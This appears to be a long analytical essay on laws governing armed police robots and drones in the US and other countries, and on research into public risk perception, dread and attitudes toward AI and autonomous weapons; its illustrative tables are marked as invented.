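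A ban on buying armed machines is easier to enforce than a ban on using them, because a council can check contracts and budgets in advance, whereas a forbidden use comes to light only after someone is hurt. Virginia bans the deployment of weaponized drones, and a separate section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, bars police agencies from acquiring them, along with grenade launchers and .50-caliber rifles. That section does not mention ground robots. A purchase ban alone would not have changed anything in Dallas, where police already owned both the robot and the explosive. EFF therefore also wants limits on what police may do with multi-purpose machines.

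Penalties tend to fall on civilians. California's bill would have made a violation an infraction, which normally brings only a fine, and the Massachusetts bill would require prison, but neither penalty would apply to police who act within an exemption. Virginia's drone statute makes illegally obtained evidence inadmissible, which is a serious sanction when police use a drone to film a backyard without a warrant. It does little for a man injured by a drone, because his injury is not evidence against him. The right to sue in the Massachusetts bill would help him more, since he would not depend on prosecutors who work with the police every day.

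### Is it too early to legislate?

When Oklahoma legislators considered a ban, The Oklahoman, the state's largest newspaper, called it "a solution in search of a problem" because no police officer there had shot anyone with a drone. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that legislators should not have to wait for such a shooting before acting.

The newspaper's objection is weak because most early bans have taken nothing away from police. Atlanta's ban covered a weapon its police did not have. Police departments in Virginia and Maine have worked under their states' bans for years while flying ordinary drones. An early ban also avoids a fight over equipment that a department has already bought and trained with.

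Opponents can't call the problem imaginary when police already use the thing a bill would forbid, but a ban would then deprive police of a tool they use. California's bill would have ended the use of robots with tear gas or pepper spray in sieges, and it failed despite unanimous votes. San Francisco is a partial exception, since supervisors took away a power that police had asked for, though police had not been using it.

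### One standoff under four laws

Suppose a man with a rifle has shut himself in his apartment, alone, and has fired at officers through the door. He won't answer the phone. Police want to send in a wheeled robot to pepper-spray him, and an officer outside would control both the robot and the spray. The table applies four of the laws to that plan and to two variations.

| Law | Officer sprays from a robot | Officer sprays from a drone | Software decides to spray from a robot |
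|---|---|---|---|
| Maine's drone law | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| North Dakota's 2025 act | Allowed with a written policy | Allowed with a written policy | Forbidden |
| San Francisco's ban | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Atlanta's act, as introduced | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

All four laws allow the original plan. Maine's law doesn't apply to a robot on wheels, but it would stop the officer from using the spray from a drone if pepper spray makes a drone "weaponized". The plan meets North Dakota's requirement of remote control, so the department needs only a written policy. San Francisco's ban and Atlanta's act concern lethal force, and pepper spray ordinarily isn't lethal.

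As the last column shows, only North Dakota's act would clearly forbid software from choosing when to spray without an officer's decision. Atlanta's would too if the final text matches WSB-TV's description. North Dakota's clear ban is surprising because its legislature was chiefly deciding how police could use less-lethal weapons, while Atlanta's council was worried about autonomous machines.

San Francisco's police would still need approval under AB 481 before using a robot in a way their policy does not cover, and federal aviation rules restrict weapons on drones nationwide. The officers would also have to show that the force was reasonable, which is easier if they used it on a man who had just shot at them than on someone who only refused to come out.

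Newsom vetoed AB 2681, which would have banned all three versions in California, as his veto message assumed. Under the Massachusetts bill, police could probably send in the robot with the spray, because a man firing through a door is an imminent threat, and they would have to include the robot in their next report.

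## Where have other democracies drawn the line?

Police in India and Israel have dropped tear gas on crowds from drones, and neither country held a local vote first. American legislators have only debated the practice. Police in Germany, France and Britain do not seem to have done the same, and one German state has banned armed police drones.

### India

In February 2024, thousands of farmers, most of them from the northern state of Punjab, set out for Delhi to demand a legal guarantee of minimum prices for their crops. Police in neighboring Haryana blocked the highway at Shambhu, on the state border. On February 13 they began dropping tear gas shells on the farmers from remote-controlled drones. Tejvir Singh, a farmer, told Scroll, an Indian news site, that the protesters first took the drones for cameras and could not hear them over the noise. A police official said drones could deliver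 the shells farther than the usual launchers. The extra range also lets police gas people at the back of a crowd, who may be far from the barricades.

Some farmers flew kites to bring the drones down (Sharma, *Battleground Shambhu*). The main official objection came from a district administrator in Punjab, who asked his counterpart in Haryana not to send drones into Punjab's territory (Rediff, *Farmers' stir*, 2024). Haryana's home minister said the request surprised him (The Tribune, *Haryana hits back after Punjab objects to use of drones*). The two governments were arguing about a border, and neither asked whether police should gas crowds from the air.

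The courts did not settle that question either. On the day the drones first appeared, judges of the Punjab and Haryana High Court remarked that force "should be the last resort", NDTV (2024) reported. The case then turned to the death of Subhkaran Singh, a farmer killed during the protests. The court set up a committee to investigate, and Malik reports that it placed his death inside Haryana. In July the court ordered Haryana to remove its barricades, according to The Wire. Haryana appealed, and by February 2026 the highway was open again. In *State of Haryana versus Uday Pratap Singh* (2026), the Supreme Court of India said it was time to close the proceedings, in an order that does not mention drones.

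Indian law offers few other limits. In 2021 the government exempted all state police forces from its new drone rules, and it soon replaced those rules with looser ones. Dhruv Somayajula, a legal researcher, told Scroll that police drone surveillance now relies "on good faith as opposed to legal safeguards". Police may also disperse crowds, but no statute sets how much force they may use, according to Hindustan Times' *Lathi-charge, tear gas at CJP protests* (2026), published after police used batons and tear gas on protesters in Delhi that July. Judges have required force to be necessary, proportionate and minimal, but they usually apply these tests only after someone has been hurt.

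The government of the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on farmers from Punjab, who could not vote in its elections. Haryana's voters returned the same party to power in October 2024, but they were also voting on many other issues, so the result is weak evidence of what they thought of the drones.

### Israel and the Palestinian territories

Israel seems to have been the first country to use tear-gas drones on crowds, during protests along the Gaza border fence in March 2018. According to DroneDJ (2018), the army said the Border Police, a branch of Israel's national police, had flown the drone shown in an early video.

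*The Gaza Strip and Israel*, a case study by Physicians for Human Rights and INCLO, a network of civil liberties groups, describes widespread use of the drones over the following months. A United Nations inquiry found that one drone had dropped gas on a clearly marked field hospital. The drones carry cameras, so either the operator misjudged the target or the canisters missed it. The case study calls the weapon inherently inaccurate and warns that canisters may fall on people's heads.

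In the same protests, Israeli forces killed about 200 Palestinians with live ammunition, so the drones did not replace guns at the fence. Nobody can know how many more people soldiers would have shot without the drones.

The police later used the drones in Jerusalem and the West Bank, despite having permission only for rare cases, according to The New Arab's *Israel deploys 'tear gas drones' against Palestinian protests* (April 2021), which cites the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights date the first use against Israeli citizens to January 2022, when Bedouin in the Negev desert protested over land. That spring, police dropped gas on worshippers at the Al-Aqsa mosque compound in Jerusalem while responding to riots there. In early 2026 a police purchasing committee approved three more systems for about $49,000, according to The Muslim News' *Ramadan under fire*.

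In September 2022 the Israeli army also installed a remote-controlled launcher at a checkpoint in Hebron, in the West Bank. It can fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets, according to The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians* (2022). An army spokesman said the army was only examining such systems and that they would not fire live ammunition, according to a Haaretz report that AURDIP reposted as *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*.

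Most of the people exposed to these machines cannot vote for the government that uses them. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in Israeli elections. Most Palestinians in East Jerusalem are permanent residents who may vote for the city council, which does not run the police. The Bedouin of the Negev are citizens with full voting rights, but they are a small minority.

Israel used the drones first on people who could not vote in its elections and last on its citizens. The reason may be that governments are freer to try new weapons on people who can't vote against them. But Israeli forces faced the largest and most violent crowds at the Gaza fence, and that alone could explain why they used the drones there first.

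### Germany, France and Britain

Each German state has its own police law. Bavaria's Police Tasks Act, as rewritten in 2018, sets out what police drones may record and forbids arming them with weapons of any kind. Like Maine's, the ban does not cover ground robots. It was part of a rewrite that tens of thousands of people marched against in Munich, mainly because the rewrite widened police powers of surveillance and early intervention. Germany's recent debate has been about stopping other people's drones. In October 2025 the federal cabinet approved a bill to let federal police shoot them down.

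In France the dispute has been about cameras on police drones. Paris police used drones to enforce the coronavirus lockdown in 2020 and then to watch protests, and the country's highest administrative court ordered them to stop both times. In May 2021 the Constitutional Council struck down the part of a new law that authorized police drones, because it lacked privacy safeguards. A narrower law from January 2022 requires official authorization for drone flights and bans sound recording and facial recognition, but it does not deal with weapons. A government decree lists the grenades and launchers that police may use on crowds, so ministers could probably add armed drones to the list without a vote in parliament.

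Britain has no statute on armed police drones either. In England and Wales, police need approval for a new type of less-lethal weapon from the home secretary, the national minister responsible for policing. The best-known refusal involved water cannon, armored vehicles whose crews spray crowds with water. Boris Johnson, then the elected mayor of London, bought three used ones from the German police in 2014. The home secretary, Theresa May, refused to license them the next year, citing the risk of serious injury and Britain's tradition of policing by consent. Johnson's successor as mayor sold them for scrap.

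All three countries also answer to the European Court of Human Rights, which allows police to kill only when it is "absolutely necessary". In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the court found that Britain had violated the right to life when soldiers shot three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar. It accepted that the soldiers honestly thought they had to fire, but faulted how their superiors had planned the operation. A European police chief who copied the Dallas robot would have to defend the planning of the whole siege. In *Abdullah Yaşa v. Turkey* (2013), the court held that police should not have fired a tear gas canister directly at a crowd, where it hit a 13-year-old boy in the face. A canister falling from a drone creates a similar danger.

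### Christof Heyns on police without a body

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, made the fullest human rights argument against such machines. His 2014 UN report considered remote-controlled and autonomous machines in policing, both lethal and less-lethal.

Heyns began with how policing differs from war. A soldier may attack an enemy because of who he is, but a police officer has a duty to protect even the person she is about to hurt. She must therefore look at the individual case, including what that person intends. Unmanned machines also usually can't make arrests, so the main thing they can do is use force. When he presented the report, Heyns said an armed drone "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", such as helping people who need it (University of Pretoria's *A drone is not a cop*).

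He said autonomous machines also raised concerns about the rights to life and dignity. Protecting the right to life requires someone to judge how much force a situation permits, and he doubted that software could understand human intentions well enough to do this. The right to dignity concerns how it feels and what it means to have a machine use force on you. He thought people could easily see sending a drone against striking mine workers as "less than human treatment", even if its weapon was less-lethal. UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights* reports that he also asked who would be responsible when something went wrong.

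In his report, Heyns urged governments to consider whether such weapons could ever be lawful. He did not declare them illegal, although campaigners sometimes cite him as having done so. Human Rights Watch went further in 2025, arguing that force by autonomous weapons would be arbitrary and would violate the right to peaceful assembly.

His argument about judgment is strong as long as machines are bad at judging people, but it could weaken as they improve. The argument from dignity does not depend on accuracy, but anyone making it has to explain why a machine is worse than a person with a rifle. South African police shot dead 34 striking miners at Marikana in 2012, two years before the report. Using drones to pepper-spray the miners might have offended their dignity, but it would probably have killed far fewer of them.

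In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would violate the passengers' dignity by treating them as mere objects. But the court held that shooting down a plane with only attackers aboard would respect their dignity, since they would be facing the consequences of their own choices. On that reasoning, dignity is a stronger objection to gassing a crowd from the air than to using a robot against a gunman like the one in Dallas.

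### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons in war. Its first article, as amended, excludes "situations of internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots" (Austrian Parliament). The talks therefore leave policing largely aside. Human Rights Watch (2025) prefers the UN General Assembly, partly because it can consider human rights as well as the law of war.

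The convention's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. It had settled on elements for a possible agreement but not on whether the agreement would be binding, according to a United Nations meeting transcript. The decision fell to a conference in Geneva in November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on rules. Because the convention works by consensus, any one country could block them.

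The conference ended on November 21 with a promise to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that governments did not commit to the binding rules the UN secretary-general had wanted. The UN's disarmament chief still called the outcome a "significant achievement".

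Even a treaty banning autonomous weapons in war might not have changed much for police. International law bans tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it, and such a treaty could leave the same gap. Heyns, who had once written about "lethal" autonomous robots, saw the problem early and decided that the word wrongly excluded the less-lethal weapons police are more likely to use.

### What differs between the countries

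| Place | Who decides on armed police drones | Can the people exposed vote for them? | Do police normally carry guns? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haryana, India | State government | Farmers from Punjab cannot | Many constables carry only batons | Used on crowds |
| Israel and the Palestinian territories | National police and army | Most cannot | Yes | Used on crowds |
| Bavaria, Germany | State parliament | Yes | Yes | Banned |
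| France | National government | Yes | Yes | No specific ban, no known use |
| England and Wales | Home secretary | Yes, through national elections | No | No specific ban, no known use |

In the United States, city councils have stopped police machines where the law gave them a vote. None of the five places in the table relied on a city council. Bavaria's state parliament passed a ban, French courts stopped the camera drones, and a British minister stopped the water cannon. In these three cases, as in San Francisco, someone outside the police had the power to refuse. In Haryana and Israel, the authorities that wanted the drones could approve them on their own.

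Voting rights explain the cases fairly well, since police used gas drones mainly on people who could not vote for those in charge. But the Negev Bedouin could vote, and police gassed them anyway. Minorities who can vote still need allies to win, as Black residents did in San Francisco, where they are about 5% of the population.

Whether police carry guns explains less about where democracies draw the line. Bavaria's officers are armed, and its parliament still banned armed drones. The United Kingdom allows a clearer comparison, because police in Northern Ireland carry guns and have water cannon, while most officers in England have neither. But the decades of political violence in Northern Ireland could explain both differences.

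Public opinion on armed police drones is mostly unknown. There seem to be no published polls of Indians, Israelis or Palestinians on tear-gas drones, or of Germans, French or British people on whether police drones should carry weapons. Cross-national surveys on military AI cover its use in war rather than policing. The nearest British evidence is a YouGov poll taken during the riots in English cities in August 2011, in which nine in ten people supported using water cannon and a third supported live ammunition. May turned down the water cannon four years later, when there was no rioting.

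## What makes people dread one risk and accept another?

Few pollsters have asked the public about armed police machines, but since the 1970s psychologists have studied how people judge other dangers. They wanted to explain why someone might drive to work without worrying but campaign against a nuclear power plant, even though cars kill far more people. They found that people's judgments depended only partly on death tolls, and also on whether they had chosen the risk and whether a single accident could kill thousands.

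### Starr's ratio of 1,000 to one

The American engineer Chauncey Starr gave an early and influential answer in *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969). He assumed that society had arrived at acceptable trade-offs between benefit and danger by trial and error. If so, accident records and economic data would show how much risk people were willing to take, without anyone having to ask them. Researchers call this the revealed preference method.

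Starr estimated the deaths per hour of exposure and the yearly dollar benefit per person for several activities, some voluntary, such as skiing, and some involuntary, such as living with electric power. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. He also concluded that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

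The figure of 1,000 rests on very little data. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) reanalyzed Starr's numbers. His involuntary curve had only four points: cars, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had calculated no benefit for natural hazards, so he placed that point arbitrarily. Without it, the best-fitting curve made acceptable risk rise with about the sixth power of the benefit, compared with a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities. The two curves cross, so the ratio between them is not fixed. The points were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but another method gave about $100.

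Otway and Cohen also objected that people act on the risks they perceive, while accident records show only the actual risks. Living with a danger doesn't show that people agreed to it, because they may have been unable to avoid it. Still, Otway and Cohen thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk probably affected whether people accepted it. Starr himself had attached caveats to his formulas.

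### Asking people directly

For *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues gave questionnaires to 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization. In their approach, which became known as the psychometric paradigm, researchers have people rate many hazards on many qualities, then look for the few factors behind the ratings. For *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in 2013 with 75 Americans, keeping the original wording wherever they could.

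The researchers begin with a list of hazards, which originally had 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food coloring, handguns, nuclear power and police work. Some participants rank the hazards by risk of death and give the least risky a score of 10, then give a hazard 20 if it seems twice as risky. Others score the benefits in the same way. Everyone then says whether each risk is acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity should be.

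Next, participants rate each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, how well scientists understand it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Another is how far a person could avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence". This is narrower than perceived control, which is how far the people exposed to a risk believe that they, or someone answerable to them, can limit or stop it. Airline passengers can't prevent a crash through their own skill, but they may believe that elected officials can make airlines safer.

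The researchers average the answers, which gives each hazard nine numbers. Many of the qualities are correlated. For instance, people tend to see voluntary risks as familiar and controllable. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying variables that could account for these correlations.

A small example shows how this works. All the average ratings in it are invented.

| Hazard (invented ratings) | Hard to control | Kills many at once | New | Poorly understood | Strict regulation wanted |
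|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Food coloring | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| X-rays | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Passenger flights | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Nuclear power | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

"Hard to control" and "kills many at once" have a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be perfect, and "new" and "poorly understood" have a correlation of 0.96. Neither of the first two qualities is meaningfully correlated with either of the others, so two factors can replace the four columns and still capture about 98 percent of the variation. The first factor is a simple version of dread risk, and the second is a simple version of unknown risk.

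Averaging each pair gives a rough score for each factor, though real studies weight the qualities instead. Nuclear power scores 6.5 for dread and 5.5 for unknown, passenger flights score 6 and 2, food coloring scores 1.5 and 6, and bicycles score 2 and 1.5. On a chart with one factor on each axis, nuclear power and bicycles are in opposite corners.

The last step is to compare the scores with how strictly people want each risk regulated. In this example, this preference has a correlation of 0.96 with the dread score and only 0.24 with the unknown score. People see food coloring as at least as new as nuclear power, but they want much looser rules for it.

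### What the real ratings showed

The real studies also found two main factors. The table shows how closely each quality was related to each factor. A number near 1 means a strong link, and one near 0 means almost none. A negative number means the quality goes with a low score on the factor. Some signs are reversed from the original so that a higher rating always means more of the quality named in the row.

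| Quality | Unknown, 1978 | Dread, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Hard to control | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Kills many at once | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
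| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Likely to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

In 1978, lack of control fell into the same factor as newness and ignorance, and the second factor mostly reflected whether an accident would be fatal. In 2013, lack of control fell into the same factor as dread. Whether loss of control is part of dread therefore differs between the studies, which matters when explaining a protest by "dread and loss of control". Both samples were small, and Fox-Glassman and Weber treat such shifts as rough impressions. People in 2013 still ranked the 30 risks in much the same order as in 1978, with a correlation of 0.83.

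The usual definitions of dread risk and unknown risk come from the team's later work, which covered up to 90 hazards and 18 qualities. Slovic summarized that work in a 1987 article in *Science*. Dread risk covers risks that people feel are uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, unfairly distributed and involuntary. Unknown risk covers those they feel are new, unobservable, slow to cause harm and poorly understood.

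*Rating the Risks* reports that nuclear power had the worst profile, scoring at or near the bad end on every undesirable quality. X-rays also involve radiation, but people saw them as more voluntary and familiar and dreaded them less. Almost 40 percent of participants expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year. An official study at the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths.

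Experts' ratings of risk closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year, but ordinary people's ratings followed it only moderately. Yet when researchers asked ordinary people to estimate deaths, their estimates were somewhat similar to the technical ones, according to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. Experts and the public seem to have meant different things by "risk".

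For the public, dread was the more important factor. Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted to reduce its risk and regulate it strictly. The 2013 study supports this less clearly. In 1978, people wanted the biggest safety improvements for the hazards they thought riskiest, but in 2013 that link was weak and not statistically significant. The 2013 participants may have misunderstood the question, because on average they wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer but were content with the current risk from handguns, which they had rated the most dangerous item on the list.

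### Why a small accident can matter

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died at the time, and experts expected few if any later cancer deaths. But the accident led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power, and reactors around the world ran less.

Analysts had tried to estimate the social cost of an accident from its death toll alone. One common formula was N^α, where N is the number of deaths and α is greater than 1, so that one big accident counts for more than many small ones with the same total. If α is 2, an accident that kills ten people counts as much as a hundred accidents that kill one person each. The formula gives Three Mile Island, which killed nobody, a social cost of zero, and that can't be right.

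Slovic and colleagues proposed that accidents also have signal value, meaning they give people information about how dangerous a technology is. They asked 21 women to judge ten imaginary accidents. A bus skidding on ice gave people little information, because everyone knows buses sometimes skid. A crash caused by a badly designed steering system in a new car was more worrying, because every car of that model might have the same fault. The number of deaths largely determined how much suffering participants thought an accident caused, but it had no relation to how much the accident worried them or how much effort they wanted to put into preventing another.

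In a second study, 78 students rated how strong a warning an accident with one or two deaths would be for each of 30 hazards. This rating, the hazard's signal value, had a correlation of 0.58 with dread and 0.71 with unknown risk. Squaring these correlations shows that dread accounts for about 34 percent of the variation in signal value and unknown risk for about 50 percent. Because the two factors are largely independent, together they account for about 84 percent. Unknown risk matters more for signal value than for people's wishes for regulation.

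This reaction can be reasonable. A failure in an unfamiliar system may show that the system is more dangerous than its designers thought, whereas one more bus accident adds little to what we know about the risk of buses. But the studies did not test whether people adjust their fears by the right amount.

### The social amplification of risk

Most people learn about accidents from others. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) used this to explain why apparently minor events sometimes cause huge public reactions. They compared information about a danger to a signal that passes through "stations", including scientists, journalists, activist groups, public agencies and friends. Each station selects some of the information, interprets it and passes on its own version, which may make the danger seem greater or smaller.

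People then act on what they have heard. They may protest, stop buying a product or demand new rules, which can in turn lower property values, raise insurance bills or damage similar industries. The accident at Three Mile Island may even have made people more worried about chemical factories and genetic engineering.

The process can also make people worry too little. Kasperson and colleagues cited radon gas in homes, smoking, driving without a seat belt and a cancer-causing mold toxin in peanut butter. Officials can also shape what the public hears about. In 1984 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency was studying ethylene dibromide, a chemical used on soil and grain. The agency concentrated on food and water because people were anxious about them, although it knew that leaded gasoline was also a major source of exposure.

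The theory of social amplification of risk describes cases like the week between San Francisco's two votes, when attention grew without any new evidence. But it fits almost any outcome, because a protest can be read as society amplifying the risk and the lack of one as society weakening it. Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling" framework and said only time would tell whether it could predict public reactions.

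### Hazards differ, and so do people

The psychometric studies average people's answers, so they show why the public treats nuclear power differently from bicycles, but not necessarily why one person fears nuclear power and a neighbor doesn't.

To check this, Slovic and colleagues went back to the answers of 95 participants and compared people's ratings of the same hazard. If the theory held for individuals, those who thought a hazard was harder to control should also have thought it riskier. For six of the nine qualities, including control and voluntariness, they found almost no such link. The link was stronger for dread, with a correlation of at least 0.2 for 13 of the 30 hazards, and for the likelihood of death, with a correlation that high for 22.

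They replied, fairly, that averaging removes the careless mistakes in one person's answers, and that if everyone dreads nuclear power equally, dread cannot explain why some people think it riskier than others do. Gardner and colleagues had avoided the second problem in 1982 by surveying 367 people with very different views, from members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, to nuclear engineers. When they compared people, they found many of the same links that earlier studies had found by comparing hazards.

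In 1982, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that psychometric studies ignore the social processes that determine which dangers a society fears. That year Otway, who had helped rework Starr's numbers, wrote with a colleague that arguments about risk were really about whether institutions were legitimate and who benefited and who was harmed. Slovic and colleagues answered that knowing how people think about risk can still inform policy, even if it can't settle every dispute.

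Later research partly supports the critics. In an experiment published in 2009, Dan Kahan and colleagues, including Slovic, gave some Americans balanced information about nanotechnology. People who valued hierarchy and individualism and people who valued equality and community held similar views without the information but diverged after reading it. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found in 2000 that trust in the authorities responsible for a hazard strongly predicted how risky people thought it was, but mainly for hazards they knew little about. However, the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that worldviews, as measured by questionnaires, explained only a small part of the differences in perceived risk.

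Much of this disagreement is about which differences to explain. Dread explains well why people fear one technology more than another. Worldview and trust better explain why people disagree about the same technology, as Minneapolis residents did about police drones.

### Is dread just another word for severity?

The dread factor includes whether a hazard kills many people at once and whether an accident would be fatal. It may therefore measure how bad people expect an accident to be rather than a special feeling of horror.

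*Judging dread* (Griffiths, 2015), a doctoral thesis, tested how emotion affects judgments of risk in 1,838 people from 28 countries. Some answered questions in neutral language and others answered emotionally worded versions. The emotional wording mainly affected answers about personal control and voluntary choice, and made little difference to how severe people thought the consequences would be. Griffiths concluded that the dread factor is mostly an unemotional measure of severity, and that emotion has more to do with control and choice.

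This seems to conflict with an earlier result. *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (Gregory and Mendelsohn, 1993) reanalyzed the average ratings of 84 hazards from Slovic's data. It found that people gave higher risk ratings to hazards they expected to kill more people in a year, but did not dread those hazards more. The two results are compatible if dread reflects how terrible an accident would be but not how rarely it would happen. That would also explain why a good safety record might not reassure people about a technology they dread.

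Gregory and Mendelsohn also cast doubt on Starr's emphasis on choice. Voluntariness predicted dread when they tested it alone, but the link almost disappeared once they accounted for other qualities. They suggested that voluntariness might stand in for something else, such as fairness or personal benefit. People may mind an involuntary risk mainly because somebody else gets the benefit. Their analysis doesn't show whether control matters, because they left it out, reasoning that risk managers could do little to change it.

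### Do people dislike what they dread, or dread what they dislike?

Gregory and Mendelsohn found that people gave lower risk and dread ratings to things that brought them pleasure or helped the economy. Participants were supposed to judge only the danger, but they seem to have lowered their ratings because of the benefits. A risk rating may therefore partly measure whether someone likes a technology.

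In an experiment published in 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues found that telling people a technology had large benefits tended to make them think it less risky, although they had learned nothing new about its risks. The researchers proposed that people judge both risks and benefits by their general feeling about the technology.

Explanations based on dread have a serious problem. Someone who already dislikes a company or an agency may rate its machine as uncontrollable and catastrophic for that reason. Dread and opposition would then be correlated, but reducing the dread might not reduce the opposition. The psychometric studies cannot rule this out, because the same people usually rate both a hazard's qualities, such as how controllable it is, and its risk. They do show that dislike is not the whole explanation. In both 1978 and 2013, hazards with greater benefits did not have lower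 average risk ratings. In 2013, at least, different people rated risk and benefit, so one person's general feeling could not affect both.

### How people judge AI

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) used a simplified version of the method to study how people see AI. They surveyed 1,100 people chosen to resemble the German population. Each person read 15 of 71 short statements, such as "AI improves our health", and rated how likely, risky and useful each development was and whether it would be good or bad overall.

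On a scale from −100 to 100, the average rating was 35 for risk, −5 for benefit and −20 for overall value. Participants thought AI was most useful for medical diagnosis. They rated criminals misusing AI worst overall, followed by AI that "decides about our death" and AI that "supervises our private life". The last two resemble what people fear from police machines, though the statements did not mention the police.

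Benefit affected people's overall judgment more than risk did. Across the 71 statements, an increase in benefit of one standard deviation (a typical difference) raised the overall rating by 0.67 standard deviations, while the same increase in risk lowered it by 0.49. Together they explained about 96 percent of the variation in overall value. Such a close fit is unsurprising, since a development that someone finds useful and safe is almost by definition one that they think good.

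The same team later compared people instead of statements. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compares these Germans with 119 AI researchers.

| Group | Average risk | Average benefit | Overall value | Weight of benefit | Weight of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 35 | −5 | −20 | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| AI researchers | 19 | 15 | −4 | 0.62 | −0.20 |

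Benefit counted for about twice as much as risk among the public and about three times as much among the researchers. The public also rated human loss of control over AI as more likely than the researchers did. But the researchers were people the team could reach, mostly in Germany, and 11 of them said they had only basic knowledge of AI.

If people weigh benefit more heavily than risk, showing them that a machine is useful might win more support than telling them it is safe. Gregory and Mendelsohn had suggested the same for hazardous technologies in general. The German surveys are weak evidence for this, because they recorded opinions at one time and did not test whether a change in perceived benefit would change support.

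Brauner and colleagues' risk ratings also can't show whether people dread AI in Slovic's sense. The survey asked how risky each development was, but not whether it was catastrophic, involuntary or hard to control, so Slovic's two factors can't be derived from the answers. Statements like "AI supervises our private life" didn't specify whether a company, a government or a family member would be using the AI.

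## Do people object to the weapon, the automation or both?

Someone who objects to a robot that shoots people on its own may object to the gun, to the absence of an officer, or only to the two together. Researchers can separate these objections by describing machines that differ in one respect at a time and comparing people's reactions. After Dallas police killed Micah Johnson in 2016, a writer on the political science blog Duck of Minerva observed that the debate about robots and force had mostly concerned armed conflict. These experiments still deal almost entirely with military weapons.

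Some of these findings may carry over to policing. In a siege, as in a war, people may care whether a machine takes over a decision and whether it will hit the wrong person. The level of support probably doesn't carry over, because police have less freedom to use force than soldiers do. Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, notes that the state authorizes police to use violent force only in certain circumstances, to protect people from an immediate threat. People who answer questions about war also think about foreign rivals, but a city's police department is not in an arms race with another country. *Adopting AI* (2023) cites a 2018 poll in which American support for AI weapons rose from 30 to 45 percent if adversaries were building them.

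Support for force at home also depends on what the force is for. Blankshain, Cohn and Lupton, in *I'm from the Government, and I'm Here to Help*, found that Americans were less willing to support interventions in response to protests than to terrorism or natural disasters. Their experiment did not involve robots, but it suggests that people's opinions about an armed robot at a siege are a poor guide to their opinions about one at a march.

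The table uses invented percentages to show how support for four police machines might look under different objections.

| What people object to (invented figures) | Pepper spray, officer decides | Pepper spray, machine decides | Gun, officer decides | Gun, machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon only | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| The automation only | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Each separately | 60% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
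| Mainly the combination | 60% | 55% | 55% | 15% |

If people object to the weapon and the automation separately, taking the decision away from the officer would lower support by, say, 20 points with either weapon. If they object mainly to the combination, it might lower support by 5 points with pepper spray and 40 with a gun, a pattern statisticians call an interaction. A poll about only autonomous lethal weapons covers one of the four combinations of weapon and decision-maker, so it can't show which objection people have.

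### Six military uses of AI

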